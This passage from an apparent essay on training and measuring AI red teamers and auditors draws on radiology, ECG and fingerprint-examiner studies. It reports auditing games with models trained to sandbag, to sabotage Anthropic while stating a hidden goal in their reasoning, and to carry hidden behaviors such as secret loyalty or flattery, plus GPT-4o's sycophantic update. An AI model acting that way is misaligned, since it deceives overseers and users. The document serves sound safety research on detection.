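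These results may understate what doctors and therapists learn from experience. Older doctors also trained earlier, and many of the studies tested whether doctors followed recent standards. A doctor may have learned a great deal from patients and still prescribe the treatment that was best in 1985. Choudhry and colleagues accept that humanism and judgment, which are hard to measure, might improve with age (American Medical News, 2005). The therapists in Goldberg's study also had little room to improve, since their patients were already doing about as well as patients in clinical trials.

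Those therapists got better only at keeping patients from dropping out early. This may have lowered their average results, if the additional patients who stayed were harder to help. The improvement also fits the idea that people learn from the outcomes they can see. A therapist notices right away when a patient stops coming, but can't see how much better a patient would have done with different treatment.

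Experience probably teaches doctors things these studies missed, but years of practice still aren't a good credential, because nobody can tell from them which doctors learned those things. Robert Fletcher, one of Choudhry's coauthors and a former internist, told American Medical News that it is "really easy as an older physician to feel like you're doing the right thing", because patients like an experienced and confident doctor. Larrick and Feiler add that doctors often see only the patients who come back, who are a biased sample.

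### A system that reports the misses

Breast screening in Australia shows how an organization can give people feedback on their misses. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If both suspect cancer, the woman comes back for more tests, and if they disagree, a third reader decides. For *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* (2017), Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 17 radiologists about how they learn to do this work.

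New readers must complete 2,000 shadow reads before they can report on their own. They read the same mammograms as everyone else, under the same conditions, and a senior radiologist then reviews the results with them. The review covers cases where the trainee agreed with the official reading, as well as cancers the trainee missed and women the trainee would have called back unnecessarily.

Feedback continues after training. Every month, readers receive the results of all the biopsies. Every three months, each reader gets a personal report with the number of mammograms they read, the share of women they called back, the cancers they found and those they missed. Many readers also work in the clinics where the women who are called back have further tests, and some attend meetings where pathologists show them the tissue and explain what it was. One radiologist said these clinics had taught readers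 to pick out lesions that look like normal tissue but are cancer.

The radiologists believed that reading many mammograms was essential, but most thought it might not improve their skill without feedback. These are the opinions of 17 people recruited at a conference, and the study did not measure whether the reports made anyone more accurate. Still, the system gives radiologists the feedback that clinicians in the other studies often lacked.

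Radiology has an advantage that is hard to reproduce in AI testing. A tumor that both radiologists miss on a scan will often keep growing until someone finds it, and a pathologist can then identify it. People may never discover a hidden fault in a model, and even if they do, they may disagree about whether it is a fault.

Even here, trainees have few misses to learn from. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so 2,000 shadow reads will include fewer than 20 cancers. A trainee who misses a quarter of them will have missed fewer than five. Radiologists therefore also practice on sets of cases with known answers, where the proportion of cancers is far higher than in ordinary work.

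### What AI testers hear back

No study has measured how often AI testers learn about their misses. The closest evidence is *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. One of the main findings was that red teamers had little contact with users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers.

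Red teamers did hear how managers felt. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win because it "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and paused sensors that fed the AI. At first, managers thought the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for promotion on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's basic design.

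Testers can easily react to a manager's anger as if their report had been a false alarm, even when it wasn't. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, every false alarm raises the threshold for giving a warning. If managers' objections have the same effect, testers will start to demand more evidence before they report a fault. Managers are also likely to resist reports of the worst faults most, because fixing a system's basic design costs more than blocking a phrase, so testers may become most reluctant to report those faults.

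Some organizations also encourage testers to assume that what they didn't check is fine. One manager told red teamers not to bother with attacks that people had already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. Testers who follow this advice won't find out whether the engineers did. On a social media company's team, four members each monitored part of a list of banned keywords. Someone with that job can learn whether the system produces the words on the list, but not whether the list leaves out something worse.

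The interviews include better examples. A team testing a therapy system met users who seemed distressed and arranged for a counselor to follow up. The team also found that standard psychological questionnaires, which work well when a therapist gives them, confused or annoyed people when an AI system gave them. The psychologists advising the team had not anticipated this, so they learned from the users' reactions too.

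The sample is small and unusual. More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, some were researchers or students, and all worked in one country. Ren and colleagues studied organizations rather than learning, so they didn't compare testers who heard about their misses with testers who didn't. The interviews still show that a tester can get plenty of reactions at work without learning much about whether their judgments were right.

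### Failures after release

Sometimes testers learn whether their judgment was right only after the public starts using a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

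This is unusually good feedback, because it came quickly and the testers' impressions were on record. It suggests that the testers had intuitively noticed something the measurements missed. But one case can't show how reliable such impressions are. To judge that, OpenAI would also need to know how often testers had felt that something was off about updates that turned out to be fine.

When a model fails after release, the lesson for the team depends on why the problem wasn't stopped earlier. If the testers never tried anything like it, they need to search more widely. If they tried it once and the model behaved well, they need to repeat their tests more. If they read the faulty output and accepted it, they made an error of judgment. If they raised a concern and someone else overruled it, as with GPT-4o, more training for testers won't help. The team can tell these cases apart only if it kept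 records of what the testers tried, saw and said before the release.

Incidents are also a biased sample of misses. Users notice flattery and complain about it, but a model may give slightly worse medical advice to one group for years without anyone noticing. A team that learns only from public embarrassments will get better at preventing them, but not necessarily at finding less visible failures. A lack of reported problems after release is also weak evidence that the testers were right, particularly if few people use the system or nobody is looking for problems.

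### Estimating misses with a second team

Larrick and Feiler describe a problem store managers have with popular products. A manager with ten coats left at the end of the season knows exactly how many people wanted one, but a manager whose coats sell out knows only that demand was higher than the stock. Managers in the second position tend to underestimate demand, even when they are trained and paid to be accurate. Similarly, a red team that is still finding faults when its two weeks run out knows that more remain, but will probably underestimate how many.

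A second team can help replace the guess with a calculation. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of animals in an area. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later count the marked animals in a new catch.

Suppose one team finds n₁ faults, another team finds n₂ without seeing the first team's results, and m faults appear on both lists. The second team found m of the n₁ faults that the first team had shown to exist, so its hit rate on those faults is m/n₁. If its hit rate on all N faults is the same, then n₂ = N × m/n₁, and therefore

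N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

If the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 5 of these are found by both, the second team's estimated hit rate is 5/20, or 25%, and the first team's is 5/15, or 33%. The estimated total is 20 × 15/5 = 60 faults. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different faults, so about 30 remain unseen. Neither team could have estimated its hit rate from its own results alone.

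The estimate is rough because the teams shared so few faults. It would be 75 if they had shared 4 faults and 50 if they had shared 6. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 55, with a standard error of about 14.

A more serious problem is that the two teams may be good at finding the same faults if they took the same course, read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and 40 are of kinds that both teams learned to look for. Each team finds half of those 40 and none of the other 60.

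| | Faults | Found by team 1 | Found by team 2 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar kinds | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **20** | **20** | **10** |

The formula gives 20 × 20/10 = 40. The teams have found 30 different faults, so they will conclude that 10 remain, when the real number is 70. Their estimate of 40 is correct only for the kinds of faults they know about.

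To see why the error goes in this direction, let a be the share of all faults that the first team finds and b the share that the second team finds. If finding a fault is unrelated between the teams, they will share N × ab faults and the formula will give the right answer. If the faults that are easy for one team are also easy for the other, they will share more than that, say N × (ab + k), where k is positive. The estimate then becomes

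N × ab/(ab + k),

which is always less than N. In the example, a and b are both 0.2 and k is 0.06, so the estimate is 100 × 0.04/0.10 = 40.

Some faults are easier for everyone to find, so k will usually be above zero even for teams that trained separately. It therefore makes sense to treat the estimate as a minimum and to choose a second team with a different background. A team of nurses and a team of security engineers would probably share fewer blind spots than two teams of security engineers.

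Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team tests only text and the other only images, they will find almost none of the same faults, and the formula will give a huge number of hidden ones. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two teams are unlikely to report the same ones. If 4 of the first team's 20 faults and 3 of the second team's 15 were not real, the correct estimate would be 16 × 12/5, or about 38 instead of 60. Someone has to check the reports before doing the calculation and decide when two of them describe the same fault. If both teams got the same dangerous answer in different ways, one person might count one shared fault and another might count two separate ones.

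The method doesn't work when both teams find nothing, because the formula divides zero by zero. Someone would have to test the teams on systems with known faults to find out how reliable their clean results are.

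## Training and testing on cases with known answers

A medical student can practice on old X-rays whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed, and find out within seconds whether each reading was right. With known-answer cases like these, learners find out about their misses as well as their false alarms, which rarely happens in ordinary testing work. Examiners can also use the cases to measure a person's skill. Most of the evidence on both uses comes from medicine and forensic science, but a few experiments have tested people who audit AI models.

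### How a case library works

*A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* (Yoon, Boutis and colleagues, 2020) used a library of 285 X-rays of children's elbows, all taken because of a suspected fracture. A radiologist had marked any abnormality in advance. A pilot group had also tried the cases, so the researchers knew how hard they were. That group got about 85% of the easy ones right and 41% of the difficult ones.

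A learner in this system sees an unmarked X-ray and a line or two about the patient. They decide whether the X-ray is normal or abnormal, say whether they are "probably" or "definitely" right, and mark where they think the problem is. After each answer, the program shows them the radiologist's mark and full report. Half the cases in the study were normal, but the learners didn't know that.

Learners have to commit to an answer before they see the correct one, because it is easy to look at a marked fracture and believe you would have seen it. Having them mark the spot shows when they have called an X-ray abnormal for the wrong reason. Normal cases matter just as much, because if every case showed a fracture, a student could get a perfect score by answering "abnormal" every time.

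Yoon and colleagues asked seven students and four doctors with radiology training to think aloud as they read X-rays. Participants relied more often on an overall impression when the X-ray was abnormal and on a deliberate search when it was normal. The study was small, but the result makes sense, because a fracture may be obvious at a glance, while ruling one out requires looking everywhere it could be. If the same is true of AI models, testers who practice only on faulty models will get little practice at the deliberate search needed to conclude that a model has no faults.

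The mix and order of cases also affect learning. *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Rajendran, Walters and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which trainees learned best when 50% to 70% of the images were abnormal, and when different abnormalities came in random order instead of in groups. After six cases of pneumonia in a row, a student can guess the seventh with barely a look at the image. Training sets with this mix contain far more abnormal cases than most real work does.

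A library for red teamers could consist of real model outputs with specialists' rulings on them. It should include plain refusals, dangerous answers, and confident nonsense that only looks dangerous. Collecting the outputs would be easy because competitions produce hundreds of thousands of them, but getting rulings reliable enough to treat as correct would be much harder.

### Learning curves

*Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation* (Waechter, Reading and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast people learn from such a library. In Canada, 314 first-year medical students practiced matching ECG rhythm strips, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, to 14 possible diagnoses. After each answer, the program showed them whether they were right, with an explanation of the case. If they were wrong, it also compared the signs of the diagnosis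 they had chosen with those of the correct one. The students got feedback on 18,466 answers in total.

At one of the two universities, the students then took an exam on strips they had not seen before. (Waechter and colleagues discarded the other university's exam because it reused practice strips, so students could have remembered the answers.) They fitted this curve to the scores:

exam score (%) = 88 × exp(−0.51 × exp(−0.47 × M))

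M is the number of 14-case practice modules a student had completed. The figures below are calculated from this curve and a second one for practice time.

| Cases practiced | Minutes of practice | Expected exam score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51 | 64% |
| 28 | 95 | 72% |
| 42 | 133 | 78% |
| 56 | 167 | 81% |
| 70 | 196 | 84% |
| 140 | 304 | 88% |

The average student needed 34 cases and a little under two hours to reach 75%. Each further module added less than the one before, and the students' accuracy during practice showed no clear improvement after about 56 cases.

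That plateau may reflect the limits of the library as much as those of the students. There were only three different modules, so after 42 cases everyone was repeating strips they had already seen. The students also chose how much to practice, and those who did ten modules may have been more diligent in other ways. The curve therefore compares the exam scores of students who practiced different amounts, which isn't quite the same as measuring how much a given student would gain from more practice.

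In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues (2025) followed ten radiology trainees and four urology trainees through 200 different cases. None had read prostate scans before. They judged whether each scan showed a suspicious area and, if so, where, and got feedback after every case. In the first 50 cases, their agreement with the experts' answers rose by 24 percentage points for the radiology trainees and 30 for the urology trainees. Agreement leveled off after 75 cases for the radiology trainees and 69 for the urology trainees.

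By the end, both groups caught about 84% of the suspicious scans and raised a false alarm on about 20% of the others. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, so they could tell the scans apart and hadn't just become more willing to report something. They did about equally well even though the radiology trainees had a median of 2.7 years of experience with medical images and the urology trainees had none. With only four urology trainees, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result fits the evidence that years in a related job are a poor substitute for practice at the task itself.

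The trainees were learning to match experts' readings of the scans, which can be wrong about whether cancer is present. Two expert readings had disagreed on 19% of the scans before the experts settled on final answers. The trainees eventually agreed with those answers about as well as the experts had agreed with each other (kappas of 0.64 and 0.61, compared with 0.63). They may have stopped improving because the answer key was too unreliable for them to learn more from it. AI testers would have the same problem with any library of cases whose answers come from a panel's opinion.

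Practice on one judgment did not guarantee progress on another, even with the same scans. The radiology trainees improved by 25 percentage points at judging whether a tumor had spread beyond the prostate, but the urology trainees showed no significant improvement over 200 cases.

Neither study measured how long the skill lasts, because the ECG exam came at the end of the course and the MRI study ended with the last case. Waechter and colleagues cite research in which students remembered more about reading ECGs in the medium term if they had taken an exam that counted, whatever method their teachers had used.

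People also have to use the library. Rajendran and colleagues offered students 100 chest X-rays and three tests, and only 2 of the 54 volunteers finished everything. Students blamed their workload, technical problems and missed deadlines. Waechter and colleagues had earlier found that students did an average of 6 practice strips when practice was optional and there was no exam. Once the course required 14 strips and an exam, the average rose to 59. If a red team builds a library and only sends its members a link, few of them will probably finish the cases.

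### Practicing until a standard is met

In mastery learning, the teacher sets a standard, and each person practices, gets feedback and retakes the test until they meet it. The amount of practice varies from person to person, whereas in most courses people get the same amount and finish with different levels of skill.

*Cost of simulation-based mastery learning for abdominal ultrasound* reports a study in which 24 trainees practiced on a simulator. To pass, they had to score 85%, the experts' median, twice within four weeks. The 21 who passed took between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 30 minutes, with a median of 2 hours 38 minutes. A fixed course of two and a half hours would have been too short for about half of them.

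Testing again after more practice matters because a first round of training often isn't enough. *Simulation-based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability* describes training in which residents learned to insert a temporary pacemaker wire, with a passing score of 28 out of 30. After the initial training, 21 of them still fell short and had to keep practicing, whereas an ordinary course would have let them return to the emergency room without reaching that score.

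The evidence that this kind of training works is fairly good. *Simulation-based education in urology* describes a 2011 meta-analysis which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught skills better than traditional clinical education. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* reports a randomized trial in which mastery learning made residents more proficient with emergency ultrasound early in their training. It attributes such results to the quality of the practice, including clear standards and feedback on each attempt, rather than its quantity. But most of these skills involve the hands as well as the eyes, and doctors largely agree on what a correctly placed wire looks like, so we can't assume that the same methods would work as well for judging whether a model is safe.

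One way to set the standard is to test novices and experts and pick the score that best separates them. *Setting proficiency standards for simulation-based mastery learning* uses this method to set a standard of 91% for an operation on broken hips, but warns that this may be too low, because novices who direct their own training tend to stop before they reach their best. *Hip-fracture osteosynthesis training* recommends 92%, the experts' average, for a similar operation. It also cites a study in which novices who trained beyond the experts' level learned more and transferred the skill better than those who stopped once they reached it.

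Both marks depend on knowing who the experts are. That is reasonable for surgeons, who have done the operation hundreds of times in front of colleagues. Nobody can yet identify expert model auditors with the same confidence, so it would be safer to base their standard on the harm a mistake would do. If a developer can tolerate missing one dangerous model in ten, auditors should practice until they catch 90% of them, even if the most respected auditors catch only 70%.

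### Auditors who didn't know the answers

Taylor and colleagues' auditing game on sandbagging, which the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2025, is the most detailed direct test of human auditors on cases with known answers. The auditors had to meet the thresholds of 90% for sandbaggers and 50% for sound models. They also had to convince a referee, who had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

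After the first 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They were also confident that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model that should be deployed.

After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, the auditors had judged two of the five correctly. They ran out of time to try their best method on every model and task. Taylor and colleagues think this method would probably have caught Oak, the other sandbagger, and cleared another sound model, but acknowledge that this is much easier to say once you know the answers.

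In an earlier trial game with five simpler models, the auditors had 40 person-hours. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other, and made no false accusations. Anyone who saw only that game would have rated the auditors much more highly.

One defeat shows that a capable team with plenty of time can be confidently wrong about both faulty and sound models, but not how often this happens. A 95% interval gives the range of true accuracy rates reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from about 0.5% to 72% for one correct answer in five, and from about 5% to 85% for two in five. A team that tossed a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time. Even these wide intervals are calculated as if the five verdicts were independent, but the same people reached all of them using the same methods and assumptions.

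One of Anthropic's own auditors did much better in another game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had trained three of the game's five models to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent first held about 2,100 conversations with the models. The auditor then had two hours with the agent's reports, and classified all five models correctly.

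The agent's summary and average scores had identified only one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor found the other two by reading some of the most suspicious conversations. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic, and finding that sentence takes patience more than subtle judgment.

The interval for five correct answers out of five runs from about 48% to 100% and overlaps with the interval for one out of five, so the two results are compatible with auditors of the same ability. The more obvious explanation is that one set of models was much harder to audit than the other. An auditor's score therefore means little unless we know how hard the cases were.

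Anthropic had earlier run a game in which four teams investigated the same model, which it had trained to have a hidden objective. That design is better for comparing teams, but it can't measure false alarms because it doesn't include a sound model. A good examination would need several teams and many models, both sound and flawed.

### Enough models to practice on

These games tested auditors but had too few cases for anyone to learn much from them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking a model about its hidden behavior doesn't reveal it.

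Sheshadri and colleagues tested the collection on an AI agent, not on people. The agent investigated each model 16 times, and its success rates give a rough idea of how difficult the cases are. Using ordinary conversation, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A teacher could use such figures to put the cases in order, as Yoon and colleagues did with their X-rays, although people may not find the same cases hard.

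The collection would need changes before teachers could use it to train auditors. Every model in it has a hidden behavior, so a teacher would have to add models without one. It also has only 14 behaviors, each in four versions, and a trainee who had seen them all once would start to recognize them.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At that rate, the 70 or so cases that the MRI trainees needed before their performance leveled off would take 3,360 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A quicker exercise would be to give trainees the complete file from a finished audit and ask them for a probability, which might take an hour. They would learn to weigh evidence but not to collect it, so they would still need some full audits.

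### Testing fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners have a job similar to that of auditors. They compare a smudged print from a crime scene with a clear print from a known person, and a court relies on their conclusion without being able to check it. For a long time, nobody measured how often examiners were wrong. Researchers now measure this by giving them pairs of prints whose true source is known.

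In the largest recent study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 working examiners gave 14,224 responses. Each examiner was assigned 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different fingers.

| Examiner's response | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Different source | 4.2% | 69.8% |
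| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not good enough to use | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The examiners almost never declared a false match, but they gave no definite answer for about a third of the pairs. They wrongly ruled out a true match 4.2% of the time, or 6.3% if we leave out the pairs they didn't decide. AI auditors who may answer "we can't tell" could also lower their error rate by declining the hard cases, so anyone who reports an error rate should also report how often the auditors declined.

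The analysis is also missing about 9% of the 15,600 responses that 156 examiners would have given by judging a hundred pairs each. If examiners tended to skip difficult pairs, the published error rates are too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* develops statistical methods to account for missing responses.

One examiner made most of the false matches, so the 0.2% rate overstates the error rate for nearly everyone in the study and greatly understates it for that examiner. Such examiners are also hard to identify with a test this size. An examiner who made no false matches on 80 pairs could still have a true rate of up to 4.5%, more than twenty times the average.

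Examiners in these studies know they are taking a test. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests tend to be easier than real cases and that people may behave differently while taking them. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds when they didn't know the samples were tests.

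The crime laboratory in Houston disguises its tests as ordinary cases so that analysts don't know when they are being tested. A separate department invents the suspects and crimes, and managers sometimes help by preparing or checking the evidence. Between 2015 and 2018, the laboratory completed 901 such tests in several fields, and analysts recognized 51 of them as tests.

CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarizes the results for 376 fingerprints. The examiners declared no false matches, but concluded that 41% of the prints had no match in the database when the right person was there. In nearly all of these cases, the examiner never saw the right person's print, because the search software hadn't suggested it. When the software did suggest the right person, examiners missed the match only twice.

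A test that only showed examiners two prints side by side would not have revealed this weakness. AI auditors also depend on software to choose what they read, as Treutlein and colleagues' auditor did with the 2,100 conversations. A test for auditors should therefore have them do the whole job with their usual tools, including choosing which conversations to read.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, make a different criticism of the fingerprint studies. They accept that examiners can be very accurate, but point out that examiners don't all follow a standard method. The error rates describe the mixture of methods the participants used, so we don't know which method works or whether someone with different training would do as well. AI auditing is probably even less standardized, and a team's score would apply only to that team using the methods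 it used in the test.

### What certificates test

OffSec, a company that trains security professionals, offers a course in AI red teaming called *AI-300*. It costs at least $1,749 and has 50 to 100 hours of material. Candidates for its certificate spend 24 hours attacking AI systems, then have another 24 hours to submit a report in which they document each chain of attacks machine by machine. OffSec grades the report for correctness and completeness.

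This is a demanding test of whether someone can turn a weakness into a working attack and explain it. It reveals much less about whether they can recognize a sound system, because the report describes successful attacks. A candidate may show excellent judgment by writing "I searched this part carefully and believe it is safe", but the report template has no obvious place for that statement.

The company also offers a training program with some features of mastery learning. According to OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* (2026), learners take a placement test, start at the stage that suits them and can take a four-hour assessment before moving on. They pass if they achieve 70% of the objectives. The assessments are optional, however, which weakens the standard.

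Auditors can take an exam from ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors. ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* (2025) describes a two-and-a-half-hour exam with 90 multiple-choice questions. About a third of the exam covers governance and risk, 46% AI operations, and 21% auditing tools and techniques. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists topics such as privacy, ethics and regulation.

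The exam is for people who already have a qualification in auditing, and it may well be a good test of whether they know the rules and vocabulary of AI. But at 100 seconds per question, nobody can investigate a model. Someone could pass without ever judging whether a real model was faulty, and a developer couldn't use their score to estimate how often their judgments would be right.

Neither certificate comes with a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or a measure of calibration. A more informative certificate would require candidates to examine unfamiliar systems, some faulty and some sound, and to state the probability that each is faulty.

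### How little twenty cases show

If an auditor takes such an exam and judges 18 of 20 models correctly, the auditor's estimated accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

The lower end of the interval is the accuracy at which someone would have a 2.5% chance of getting 18 or more cases right, and the upper end is the accuracy at which they would have a 2.5% chance of getting 18 or fewer right. The interval shrinks slowly as the number of cases grows.

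| Correct answers | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |

Overall accuracy also combines hits with correct rejections. If 10 of the 20 models were faulty and the auditor made one mistake of each kind, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so d′ is about 2.6. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 4.1, so the auditor's true d′ could be lower than Tester A's 1.68 or exceptionally high.

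A pass mark of 18 out of 20 will let some weak candidates through and keep some good ones out. A candidate who is right 75% of the time has a 9% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 32% chance of failing.

Mastery learning relies on retakes, but they make this problem worse. If the candidate who is right 75% of the time takes five different versions of the exam without improving, the chance of passing at least once is 38%. Requiring two passes, as the ultrasound course did, cuts that chance to 7%, but good candidates will also need more attempts on average.

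An examiner who cares mainly about misses needs even more cases. Even an auditor who catches every fault must be tested on 72 faulty models before the whole confidence interval for their hit rate lies above 95%, and the exam would need sound models as well. An exam of this size is feasible for a red teamer who reads outputs, who might get through 200 in a day or two, but hardly feasible for an auditor who spends a week on each model.

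Examiners can learn more from each case by asking for probabilities, which let them score an answer of 55% differently from one of 99%. They can also ask several questions about each model. Taylor and colleagues' auditors gave 21 probabilities for particular tasks, in addition to the five overall ones. But a team that is wrong about a model on one task will often be wrong about it on the next, so 21 answers about five models provide much less information than answers about 21 models.

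A group's performance is easier to measure than an individual's. Twenty auditors who each judged 20 models would produce 400 verdicts, enough for a reasonable estimate of how good auditors are on average, as long as they didn't all judge the same few models. But the average may be a poor guide to any one auditor, as the fingerprint study shows.

### Do artificial faults resemble natural ones?

The main objection to using models with known faults is that auditors may learn to recognize traces of the training that produced those faults, without getting better at finding faults that arise by accident. The X-rays in a medical library come from real patients, but researchers deliberately trained most of these models to be faulty.

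Some evidence supports this worry. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same hidden behaviors into models using either documents that described the behavior or examples of it. Their AI agent found the behavior much more easily in the models trained on documents. The most successful tool helped it identify over 80% of those models, but gave only a modest advantage on the models trained on examples. If the way a fault is made matters this much, a score on artificial faults could be far higher or lower than a score on natural ones would be.

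Taylor and colleagues accept that their models may be unrepresentative. A model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own might be easier to catch, because it might give itself away by reasoning about hiding them, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditors' methods.

The sound models can be artificial too. Those in Treutlein and colleagues' game misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the saboteurs had been compared with an ordinary Anthropic model, the misconduct scores alone would have been enough to identify all three.

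The objection is much weaker for red teamers who sort outputs, because their libraries can consist of real model answers, so only the selection is artificial. It is also weaker when the danger itself is deliberately created. For example, a model that researchers trained to cheat on its tests is a fairly good imitation of one that a malicious developer trained to do the same.

For accidental faults, a library could include old versions of models whose problems were discovered after release, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. These faults arose naturally and have been confirmed. But the library would underrepresent subtle faults, because it would include only those that somebody eventually noticed. Trainees will also have already read about the famous cases.

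Variety in the training cases is probably the best protection. *Hip-fracture osteosynthesis training* warns that its novices may have reached high scores quickly because they always operated on the same side of the same skeleton. A library of models that all became faulty in the same way would have the same weakness. A teacher can check for this weakness by training people on faults made in one way and testing them on faults made in another. If their scores collapse, they have learned to spot the method rather than the fault. Consistent scores across several methods would make it more plausible, though not certain, that people will do as well on natural faults.

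Results on artificial faults are also more useful for ruling people out than for approving them. An auditor who can't find a crude, unconcealed fault probably shouldn't be the one to declare a new model safe. Finding it shows only that the auditor can pass an easy test, so they should then be given a harder one.

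## Rare failures and planted items in live work

Roughly half the cases in a good training library are faulty, but in live work a tester may read outputs all day without encountering a real failure. The same skill produces very different results under these two conditions. Suppose Tester A (80% hits, 20% false alarms) reads 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. Tester A will report 8 of the faulty outputs and 198 of the 990 sound ones, so only 8 of the 206 alarms, or about 4%, will be right.

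Tester A makes 200 mistakes, including the two misses. Someone who passed all 1,000 outputs without reading them would make only 10. Testers who try to make as few mistakes as possible will therefore learn to report almost nothing.

### How much evidence to demand

Whether that is bad depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose an output leaves an impression x units above the midpoint between the averages for sound and faulty outputs. Such an impression is e^(d′x) times as common among faulty outputs as among sound ones. If b is the base rate, the odds that the output is faulty are therefore e^(d′x) × b/(1 − b). Reporting it is worthwhile when these odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, so the best criterion is

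c = ln[(1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′.

Tester A has a d′ of 1.68. If 1% of outputs are faulty and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best c is about 2.7, and a tester who adopted it would catch about 3% of the faults. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0, which is Tester A's current c. Demanding more evidence as faults get rarer can therefore be reasonable, but people may do so even when a miss would be disastrous.

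### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so professional experience doesn't prevent it.

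When targets are rare, people may demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may give up searching sooner. A tester with a long transcript could read a dangerous passage and not flag it, or skim and never reach it.

The effect also appears with text. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. If AI testers behave the same way, they will miss a growing share of failures as models improve and failures become rarer.

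### Why feedback can make it worse

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. In each comparison, people searched images under two conditions, with targets in 1% to 30% of the images in one and 40% to 60% in the other.

When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, well within chance (p = 0.27), so they could still tell targets from other things about as well as before.

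The criterion moved about 0.97 standard deviations further in studies that gave feedback after every image than in studies without feedback. This is probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing there. People learn that "no" is almost always the right answer, and they say it more readily.

The evidence on feedback is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The 95% interval for the extra shift runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the extra shift could be very small. Studies with and without feedback may also differ in other ways. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But some experiments that varied feedback directly are consistent with the result. In one that Caruso and colleagues cite, novices and experts looked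 for rare cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter with feedback, and neither did so significantly without it.

This result can be reconciled with the medical studies in which trainees improved quickly with feedback on every case, because feedback teaches people how common faults are as well as how to recognize them. Learning the base rate does no harm in a training library full of faulty cases, but it may be most of what a tester learns in live work, where only one in every few hundred outputs has a fault.

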